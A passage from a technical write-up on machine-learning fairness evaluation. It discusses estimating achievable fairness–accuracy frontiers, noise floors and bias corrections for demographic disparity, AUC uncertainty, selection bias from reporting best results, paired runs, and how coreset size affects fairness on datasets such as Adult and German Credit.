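
The same fairness correction can reduce a classifier's accuracy much more on one dataset than on another. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) applied the same full repair to Adult and German Credit. Balanced accuracy fell from about 74% to 72% on Adult, but from about 72% to 50% on German Credit, which is no better than chance.

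Two groups of researchers have tried to estimate the best tradeoff that a dataset allows, so that a result can be compared with something attainable instead of with perfection. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) estimates two frontiers. The "label-space" frontier, which no classifier can beat, is the best tradeoff that an oracle could achieve if it knew everyone's true label and group. The "data-space" frontier is the best that a classifier could learn from the available features. A classifier can reach the region between the two only with extra data.

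To estimate the data-space frontier, Dehdashtian and colleagues train a network that converts each record into a representation Z, a short list of numbers. The network maximises

(1 − λ) × Dep(Z, Y) − λ × Dep(Z, S)

where Y is the label, S is the group and Dep measures how strongly two things are statistically related. At λ = 0 the network considers only the label, and as λ approaches 1 it concentrates on removing information about the group. They then train an ordinary classifier on Z and measure its accuracy and disparity. Repeating this for many values of λ traces the curve. For the label-space frontier, the network also receives the true label and group as inputs.

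One of their tests used FairFace, a set of face images. The task was to predict a person's sex, and the groups were seven races. These are the results for demographic parity, with the distance from perfect accuracy and parity in the last column:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Parity gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-space estimate | 100% | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Data-space estimate | 94.4% | 0.031 | 0.064 |
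| OptNet-ARL, an existing fairness method | 93.3% | 0.058 | 0.088 |

Even the oracle has a parity gap, presumably because the proportions of men and women differ slightly between the races in the dataset. OptNet-ARL has a distance of 0.088, and the best attainable result has an estimated distance of 0.064. If that estimate is right, almost three quarters of OptNet-ARL's distance is due to the dataset.

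Dehdashtian and colleagues measure how far each method is from the estimated frontier, which is a better basis for comparing datasets. However, they first divide each difference by a maximum value, and their published distances match a calculation in which the maximum for disparity is the worst result among the methods tested. Adding a worse method would therefore shrink every distance. The calculation also gives a point of disparity about 15 times the weight of a point of accuracy on FairFace.

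The frontiers are uncertain. Dehdashtian and colleagues use the same records for training and evaluation, which could make the estimates too optimistic. They acknowledge that their method can't guarantee an optimal solution, which could make the estimates too pessimistic. A few pre-trained image models did beat the data-space frontier on FairFace, probably because they were trained on larger datasets.

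Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, handle this uncertainty with confidence intervals. For each level of accuracy, they estimate the lowest disparity that any model of a chosen type, such as a neural network, can achieve. They train a single network that takes the strength of the fairness penalty as an extra input. They vary the strength at random during training, so they can then trace the whole tradeoff curve by changing that input instead of training a new model for each point.

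Taufiq and colleagues then test the network on separate records. If its accuracy is at least 0.80 and its DD is at most 0.12, each with 97.5% confidence, then we can be 95% confident that a DD of 0.12 or less is attainable at an accuracy of 0.80, because this network has achieved it. A lower limit on DD is harder to find, since a better network might exist. They train two more networks separately and reduce the lower limit if either does better than the curve.

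They found that the curves vary a lot between datasets. A disparity close to 0 seems much easier to reach on Jigsaw, a text dataset, than on COMPAS. On CelebA, a dataset of face images, demographic disparity rises sharply once accuracy passes 90%, while on Adult and COMPAS it rises gradually. They conclude that it makes little sense to require the same maximum disparity, such as 10%, on every dataset.

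The intervals also help to judge methods. Across all the datasets and three fairness measures, 45% of the results from an adversarial method were worse than the upper limit, so their poor tradeoff is unlikely to be due to chance. For a method based on kernel density estimates, the figure was 3%. But the approach needs enough data for a separate test set. A tenth of German Credit is only 100 people, and with a test set of that size, one of the formulas Taufiq and colleagues use would give a 95% interval for accuracy that extends about 0.14 in each direction.

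*Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) objects that many ways of evaluating the tradeoff, including the method of Dehdashtian and colleagues, are too specific to one task. It proposes a general statistical test of whether the bias found in an audit comes from the algorithm or from chance. But comparisons between datasets need a separate limit for each task, which they lack.

Neither set of frontiers covers German Credit, Crime or Drug, and both use accuracy rather than AUC. Switching to AUC would require further restrictions, because otherwise setting a separate threshold for each group would remove almost all of the tradeoff. A simpler reference is the uncorrected network that Han, Chi and colleagues trained. Its scores imply that FWC's best results fall short of the best attainable by at least 0.07 on Adult and at least 0.10 on German Credit.

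### What the groups and labels represent

The same DD means different things on Crime and Adult. The groups in Crime are communities with a Black population share above or below the median, so a DD of 0.45 means that the share of communities the network labels as violent is 45 percentage points higher on one side of the median than on the other. The DD doesn't measure how the network treats Black and white people, since both live in communities on each side. The median split can also put two communities with nearly the same Black population share in different groups.

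Labels can also depend on an arbitrary cut-off, such as the $50,000 in Adult, and a different cut-off would change the base rates. Suppose five men earn $30,000, $45,000, $55,000, $70,000 and $90,000, and five women earn $20,000, $35,000, $40,000, $48,000 and $60,000. With a cut-off of $50,000, the base rates are 0.6 for men and 0.2 for women, so a classifier that makes no mistakes has a DD of 0.4. With a cut-off of $47,000, one more woman is positive, and a classifier that makes no mistakes would have a DD of 0.2.

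Scores on datasets with the same name may not measure the same thing. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists dozens of studies that use Adult, but they don't all use the same version. Kallus and Zhou's version has 30,162 people, compared with about 49,000 in the coreset experiment. Kallus and Zhou also compare races on Adult and age groups on German Credit, where Xiong and colleagues compare men with women. Xiong and colleagues describe the German Credit label as whether the bank approved the credit, while Kallus and Zhou describe it as whether the borrower avoided default. A perfect AUC would mean reproducing the bank's decisions under the first description and predicting repayment under the second.

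If the labels are biased, a fair classifier may only appear to have lower utility. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) tested this on synthetic data, where the true outcomes are known. A fair method had lower utility than an unfair one when measured against the biased labels, but about the same utility when measured against the true outcomes, with much less discrimination. The loss of AUC on a dataset with biased labels therefore can't be compared directly with the loss on one with accurate labels.

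Some researchers have responded by changing the datasets. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats Adult, COMPAS and South German Credit as the field's de facto benchmarks but acknowledges their problems. It therefore adds three tasks from New Adult, a set of census data that *Retiring Adult* (2021) introduced to replace Adult. Newer data can fix problems with one dataset, but scores from different datasets still aren't on a common scale.

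### Changes from a baseline

The scores of the network trained only on the original data show how misleading a direct comparison can be. The last three columns give the change when the strictest FWC coreset replaces those data:

| Dataset | DD | AUC | t | Change in DD | Change in AUC | Change in t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.36 | −0.10 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| German Credit | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.34 | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
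| Crime | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.46 | −0.32 | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| Drug | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.24 | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Crime has the worst distance score, 0.46, despite having the highest AUC of any dataset. Demographic disparity accounts for 97% of the squared score on Crime but 3% on German Credit. Adult and German Credit have similar scores, 0.36 and 0.34, but Adult has twice the disparity. With Han, Chi and colleagues' better-trained network, Adult scores 0.19 and German Credit 0.23, so German Credit becomes the worse of the two.

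Comparisons within one dataset avoid most of these problems, provided that the features, groups, labels and type of classifier stay the same. One can reasonably say that FWC greatly reduced disparity on Crime with some loss of AUC, and that it made little difference on German Credit. This is more informative than comparing the final scores of 0.22 and 0.33.

The size of the change in t is still hard to compare between datasets. The network's DD on German Credit was only 0.06 before FWC, so FWC could not have reduced it by 0.32. A point of AUC also offsets different amounts of disparity on different datasets. t falls by 0.03 on both Adult and Drug, but AUC rises slightly on Adult and falls by 0.05 on Drug. It is therefore better to report the changes in DD and AUC separately.

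A change in score also depends on the quality of the baseline. On Adult, FWC's score of 0.33 is 0.03 better than that of the weak network trained on the full data, but 0.14 worse than that of Han, Chi and colleagues' network. Researchers should therefore check that the baseline classifier works well before they report changes.

Averaging distance scores over datasets again assumes that the scores share a common scale. The strictest version of FWC averages 0.27 over the four datasets, compared with 0.34 for a random sample of the records. Almost all of FWC's lead comes from Crime, and without Crime both methods average 0.29. Counting the datasets on which each method scores better doesn't require a common scale, and it gives a tie, with the random sample better on Adult and German Credit and FWC better on Crime and Drug.

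## Comparing scores between subset sizes

A method's score can also change with the number of training records, which affects the classifier, and with the number of people in the test set, which affects only the measurement. A small test set adds noise and tends to make DD look higher than it is. In the coreset experiment, German Credit has both few training records and a small test set.

### From percentages to counts

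Xiong and colleagues give their coreset sizes as percentages. They say they split 75% of the data "into training/test set", which leaves the size of the test set unclear. The counts below assume that they trained on 75% of the data and tested on the other 25%, and that the coreset sizes are percentages of the training set.

| Dataset | Training records | Coreset sizes | Test records |
|---|---|---|---|
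| Adult | 36,600 | 183, 366, 733 | 12,200 |
| German Credit | 750 | 38, 75, 150 | 250 |
| Crime | 1,500 | 75, 150, 300 | 500 |
| Drug | 1,414 | 71, 141, 283 | 471 |

If the percentages refer to the whole dataset instead, the coresets are a third larger. Either way, the largest German Credit coreset (20%) has fewer records than the smallest Adult coreset (0.5%). Women make up about 31% of German Credit, so a 38-record coreset that keeps this proportion would contain about 12 women.

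The size of a coreset also affects how long the network trains. Xiong and colleagues updated the network after every 32 records and stopped after 10 passes through the data without improvement. A pass through 38 records has only two updates, so training can stop after 20 updates without improvement, compared with 230 for 733 records. The smallest coresets may therefore produce poor classifiers partly because the network has hardly trained. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* by making more passes through smaller subsets, which kept the number of updates the same.

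### The noise floor of DD

Suppose that a classifier would select men and women at exactly the same rate in an unlimited population. In a finite test set, the two rates will still differ by chance. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √(s(1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

where s is the selection rate and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the two groups. A German Credit test set of 250 people has about 78 women and 172 men. With a selection rate of 0.7, the standard error is 0.063.

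DD is an absolute difference, so a chance gap in either direction counts as disparity. A classifier with no true gap would therefore have an average DD of about 0.8 standard errors, or 0.05, which is the noise floor.

Xiong and colleagues report ten DD values for German Credit before correcting the rival methods, all between 0.00 and 0.07. These are too close to the floor to show which method treats men and women most equally. Six are below 0.05, probably because some classifiers selected nearly everyone or nearly no one, which lowers the floor. It is 0.024 at a selection rate of 0.95 and 0 for a trivial classifier.

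The standard deviations suggest that the disparity is not all noise. If a classifier treated men and women equally and had a selection rate of 0.7, noise alone would give DD a standard deviation of about 0.04. The random sample's DD of 0.07 ± 0.09 varies more than that, so its classifier probably treated men and women differently in some runs.

The floor is much lower on Adult, at about 0.006 for 12,200 test records, a third of them women's, and a selection rate of 0.2. Even the lowest DD on Adult, 0.02, is above it. On Crime and Drug, the floor is at most 0.04 if the groups are equal in size. Every DD on Crime is far above that, but FWC's DDs on Drug, 0.05 to 0.08, are close enough to the floor that FWC's true disparity could be much smaller.

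A fixed limit on DD, such as 0.10, is therefore much harder to check on a small dataset. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes statistical tests in place of fixed limits. For large groups, it uses a Wald test, which compares the gap with its standard error. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the gap would have to exceed about 0.12 on German Credit but only 0.015 on Adult. For small groups, it uses a Bayesian method, which simulates many selection rates consistent with the observed counts and reports the range of gaps between them.

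### Why averaging more runs doesn't help

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that common measures of the differences between groups are too high on average. This is true of absolute differences because, by Jensen's inequality, the average of several numbers' absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of their average. If women's selection rate is 6 points higher than men's in one run and 6 points lower in the next, the average difference is 0 but the average DD is 0.06. With more runs, the average DD of an equal classifier on German Credit would settle at 0.05 instead of falling to 0.

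One alternative is to average the signed differences and then take the absolute value. This cancels noise, but also real disparities that point in opposite directions. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) found that on COMPAS, the average of many unfair models was close to fair. A signed average is useful for checking whether a method consistently favours one group, but it can hide large disparities in the single model an organisation uses.

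Lum and colleagues instead correct the size of the gap. They measure disparity by the variance between groups, which on average exceeds the true variance by the mean of the groups' squared standard errors. With two groups, the variance is half of DD², so the correction becomes

corrected DD² = DD² − SE²

where SE² = r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₀(1 − r₀)/n₀, and r₁ and r₀ are the groups' selection rates. A negative result becomes 0.

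In the ten-person example at a threshold of 0.5, DD² is 0.36 and SE² is 0.064, so the corrected DD is √0.296, or about 0.54. At a threshold of 0.65, DD² is 0.04, which is less than the SE² of 0.08, so the corrected DD is 0 and the gap of 0.2 is not evidence of disparity in a sample of ten people.

When there are several runs, researchers should average the corrected squares and then replace the average with 0 if it is negative. Replacing negative values in each run before averaging would bring back some of the upward bias.

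The bias has little effect on the distance score when DD is small compared with 1 − AUC. On German Credit, noise in DD adds about 0.004 to t² on average, which would raise a t of 0.330 to 0.336. The bias has a much larger effect on percentage reductions in disparity. For example, the 36% reduction calculated earlier for German Credit comes from two averages that are both below the floor for a selection rate of 0.7.

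### Intervals that never reach zero

Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the test set with replacement and recalculating the measure on each one. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. For demographic disparity (DD), this interval almost never includes 0, because DD can't be negative and chance makes the groups slightly unequal in nearly every new sample.

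Lum and colleagues tested a more extreme case, with 100 groups of 50 people and a true variance of zero. Over 1,000 simulations, the 95% intervals never contained the true value, even after the correction above, because resampling adds a second layer of noise. With what they call a double correction, which subtracts almost twice as much, 99.7% of the intervals contained the true value. When the groups did differ, the intervals contained the true value 15% of the time without correction, 68% with the single correction and 95% with the double one.

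The problem is milder with two groups because the intervals are wide compared with the bias. A simple remedy in that case is to bootstrap the signed difference, which can be positive or negative.

The correction can change the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult dataset and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The ordinary intervals indicated clear disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. Some groups were tiny; the oldest made up 0.1% of the test set.

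DD has an advantage here because a selection rate uses everyone in a group, while a true positive rate uses only the people whose true label is positive. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) found that group parity was more stable than gaps in true positive rates or precision, and recommended it for small datasets. It also found that fairness measures varied more after training on fewer records, but part of that variation came from counting very few people, since the smallest samples led to only 41 test predictions of "surgeon", compared with 903 for the largest.

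### The noise in AUC

A standard approximation for the standard error of an AUC of A, with p positive and q negative people in the test set, is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (p − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (q − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (pq)

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the probability that two random positive people both outrank a random negative one, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the probability that one random positive person outranks two random negative ones.

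On German Credit, with 175 positive and 75 negative people in the test sample, an AUC of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.035. On Adult, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.006. The standard deviations between runs are far larger, at 0.11 on German Credit and 0.08 on Adult. The test sample therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variance in AUC on German Credit and less than 1% on Adult. Most of the rest must come from training, including differences in the coreset, the split and the network's random starting weights. A larger test set would make DD on German Credit much more reliable but would barely reduce the variation in AUC.

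Changing only the random seed can also cause large differences in measured fairness, according to evidence reviewed in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023). *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* describes error rates on German Credit as highly variable even after training 1,001 random forests on each of 1,000 splits, about a million models in total. Ten runs are unlikely to show whether a difference of 0.02 in t on this dataset is real.

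### Picking the best of several sizes

Xiong and colleagues reported only the best of three subset sizes. This favours lucky results, as does picking the best setting along a tradeoff curve.

Suppose subset size made no difference on German Credit. The standard deviation between runs is 0.11, so a ten-run average would have a standard error of about 0.035 if the runs were independent. The best of three such averages would be about 0.85 standard errors better than a typical one, so it would look about 0.03 better than it is. The random sample beats the best version of FWC on this dataset by only 0.02.

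Every method gets this benefit, but unstable methods get more of it. The score for k-means on German Credit has a standard deviation of only 0.02, so its gain would be about 0.005.

FWC also has more chances at a good score than its rivals, because the results include it at three values of ε. With three subset sizes, that makes nine averages, and the best of nine would be about 1.49 standard errors better than a typical one. Comparing the best version of FWC with a single rival, which has only three averages, therefore gives FWC an advantage of up to 0.64 standard errors. That is about 0.02 on both German Credit and Adult, roughly the same as FWC's lead on Adult. On Crime, where FWC's scores vary much less, the advantage would be below 0.01, too small to explain its lead of 0.06 over the best uncorrected rival.

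These figures are upper estimates because all nine attempts use the same splits, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. Still, if all the methods on Adult were equally good and equally noisy, one of FWC's three rows would rank first three times out of eight.

Reporting only each method's best score also hides the subset size that produced it. On German Credit, FWC's result could come from 38 records and another method's from 150. A fairer procedure would choose the size using validation data and then evaluate the chosen classifier on a separate test set.

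### Paired runs

Averages over ten runs vary less than single runs, so a difference between two methods' averages can be reliable even when it is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.11 on German Credit. If the two methods' runs were independent and each method had a standard deviation of 0.11, the difference between their ten-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.05.

But the runs are related, because all the methods share a split within each run and an unusually hard split tends to hurt all of them. Subtracting one method's score from the other's within each run removes this shared variation. The standard deviation of the differences is

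√(SD_A² + SD_B² − 2r × SD_A × SD_B)

where r is the correlation between the two methods' scores. If r were 0.8, the standard deviation of the differences would be about 0.07, and the standard error of their average would fall from 0.05 to 0.022. The published tables give only each method's own standard deviation, so readers can't make this calculation.

Golob and colleagues used paired runs because noise from random seeds "rivals the fairness effects themselves". They compared each run with one that had the same dataset, generator, privacy level, choice of attributes and seed, but no causal cuts. These are the average changes in DD on Adult, with 95% confidence intervals:

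| Type of generator | Cutting only the direct link | Strictest cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Marginals-based | −0.019 ± 0.022 | −0.108 ± 0.027 |
| Causal GAN | −0.020 ± 0.034 | −0.147 ± 0.032 |
| Causal diffusion | −0.001 ± 0.009 | −0.135 ± 0.011 |
| TabPFN | −0.001 ± 0.008 | −0.144 ± 0.011 |

All four intervals for the direct-link cut include zero, so this cut has no clear effect on Adult. The strictest cuts clearly reduce DD with every type of generator.

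All the runs reuse the same dataset, and pairing doesn't solve this problem. Any two training sets of 750 records from German Credit share at least 500 of them. A common correction to the variance of the average replaces the factor 1/10, for ten runs, with 1/10 + 1/3, where 1/3 is the ratio of test records to training records. This roughly doubles the standard error.

A paired test with few runs can also miss a real difference. *FairCore* (Bukkapatnam, Karuturi and colleagues) describes a coreset method that protects small groups, and reports no statistically significant loss of average accuracy in a paired test with five seeds. With five pairs, the mean difference is significant at the 5% level only if it is at least 1.24 times the standard deviation of the paired differences, so the result is weak evidence that accuracy stayed the same.

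### Does a smaller subset make a classifier less fair?

Subset size can affect fairness itself as well as its measurement. Dharmasiri and colleagues studied this on ten image and text datasets. In one of them, Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are pictured against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. As the random subsets used for training got smaller, average accuracy stayed high, but accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background fell substantially. A single overall measure such as AUC could fail to show this loss.

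The best way to choose a subset also changed with its size, so a comparison at one size may not hold at another. One method keeps the most difficult examples, those where a trained model's prediction is furthest from the true label. It gave better worst-group accuracy than random selection when the subset was more than about 10% of Waterbirds or more than 40% of two other datasets, but it often did worse on smaller subsets.

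These results are relevant to FWC because Dharmasiri and colleagues measure a subset's bias almost the same way FWC's constraint does. Their bias level is the highest value of P(a | y)/P(a), where y is the class and a is the background. By Bayes' rule, this equals P(y | a)/P(y), the outcome's rate within a group divided by its overall rate. FWC with ε = 0.1 keeps that ratio to roughly 1.1 or less, compared with 1.87 for a random 10% subset of Waterbirds. But Dharmasiri and colleagues found that a lower bias level did not reliably make the classifier more robust, especially with very small subsets. Even with equal numbers of examples from each group, choosing the most difficult ones gave worse results than choosing at random.

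There is also a theoretical reason to expect small groups to suffer. Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove that if a coreset of m records is chosen only to represent the dataset as a whole, a group's excess error is at least proportional to

σ² × (n/n_j)/m

where σ² is a variance term for the group, n is the size of the dataset and n_j is the size of the group. Halving the coreset doubles this lower limit. On German Credit, the limit for women would be about 2.2 times the limit for men if σ² were the same for both. The result concerns prediction errors, though, and a group can have more errors without a change in its selection rate.

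Research on dataset distillation gives mixed evidence. Distillation creates a small synthetic dataset that should train a model almost as well as the original. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* argues that it amplifies bias more as the synthetic set gets smaller, but the paper's own results support this on only some datasets. These are the largest gaps between groups in the share of a class that the model labels correctly, in percentage points, for an ordinary distillation method and for the same method with the paper's fairness correction:

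| Images per class | CIFAR10-S, ordinary | CIFAR10-S, corrected | UTKFace, ordinary | UTKFace, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.3 | 20.2 | 54.2 | 38.3 |
| 50 | 73.2 | 16.7 | 53.5 | 35.0 |
| 100 | 82.9 | 9.4 | 48.8 | 32.3 |

On UTKFace, the gap shrinks as the synthetic set grows, as the paper predicts. On CIFAR10-S, a set of object photographs whose class is linked to whether they are in colour or greyscale, the ordinary method's gap grows instead. This may be because the model trained on 10 images per class is only 37% accurate, and frequent errors on both groups limit how large the gap between them can be. The gap must shrink at some larger size, because training on the full dataset gives a gap of 49.0. The benefit of the correction on CIFAR10-S also grows with size, from 36 points with 10 images per class to 74 points with 100.

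Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *FairDD*, likewise attribute greater bias to the smaller size of distilled datasets. But they also trained on random subsets of the same size, so the effect of size can be separated from that of the distillation method. On CelebA with 50 images per class, the largest gap was 40.3 points after ordinary distillation, 22.9 with a random subset and 24.9 with the full dataset. In this case, the gap increased because of the distillation method rather than the smaller size.

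Other evidence suggests that having fewer records from one group may matter less than many researchers assume. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, and the gap in true positive rates stayed about the same. On Crime and one version of Adult, the gap fell slightly when the training data had no records from that group.

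*The Effect of Coresets on Demographic Bias in Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (Barham, 2026) compares four ways of choosing a coreset for text classification. Training on a coreset instead of the full dataset changed the gaps in balanced accuracy between groups, but whether the gaps grew or shrank depended on the dataset and the protected attribute. Every coreset contained 25% of the training data, so the study doesn't measure how the effect changes with coreset size.

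None of these studies measures DD, and most use images or text. They give good reason to test several sizes, but they don't show whether DD on tabular data usually rises or falls as a coreset shrinks.

### How to report results at different sizes

A study that compares subset sizes could report its results as follows:

1. **Counts.** Give the number of training records at each size, and the number of test records by group and true label. Use the same test people for every size within a run.
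2. **Every size.** Report DD, AUC, t and both selection rates at each size. If a single headline result is necessary, choose its size on validation data.
3. **A random subset of equal size.** Train on it with the same number of updates.
4. **Paired differences.** Use the same splits and seeds for every method, and report the average difference in DD, AUC and t with a confidence interval.
5. **Noise in DD.** Give the noise floor or the corrected DD beside the ordinary value, and give an interval for the signed gap.

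Some datasets are too small for precise results even with this procedure. Lowering the noise floor on German Credit from 0.05 to 0.01 would take about 6,250 test people, but the whole dataset contains only 1,000. Fourfold cross-validation would test each person once, on a model trained without that person, and lower the floor to about 0.025.

More runs would reduce the noise from training. If the paired differences in t had a standard deviation of 0.07, about 50 runs would give a 95% interval of ±0.02, but that interval would apply only to how the methods compare on these 1,000 people.
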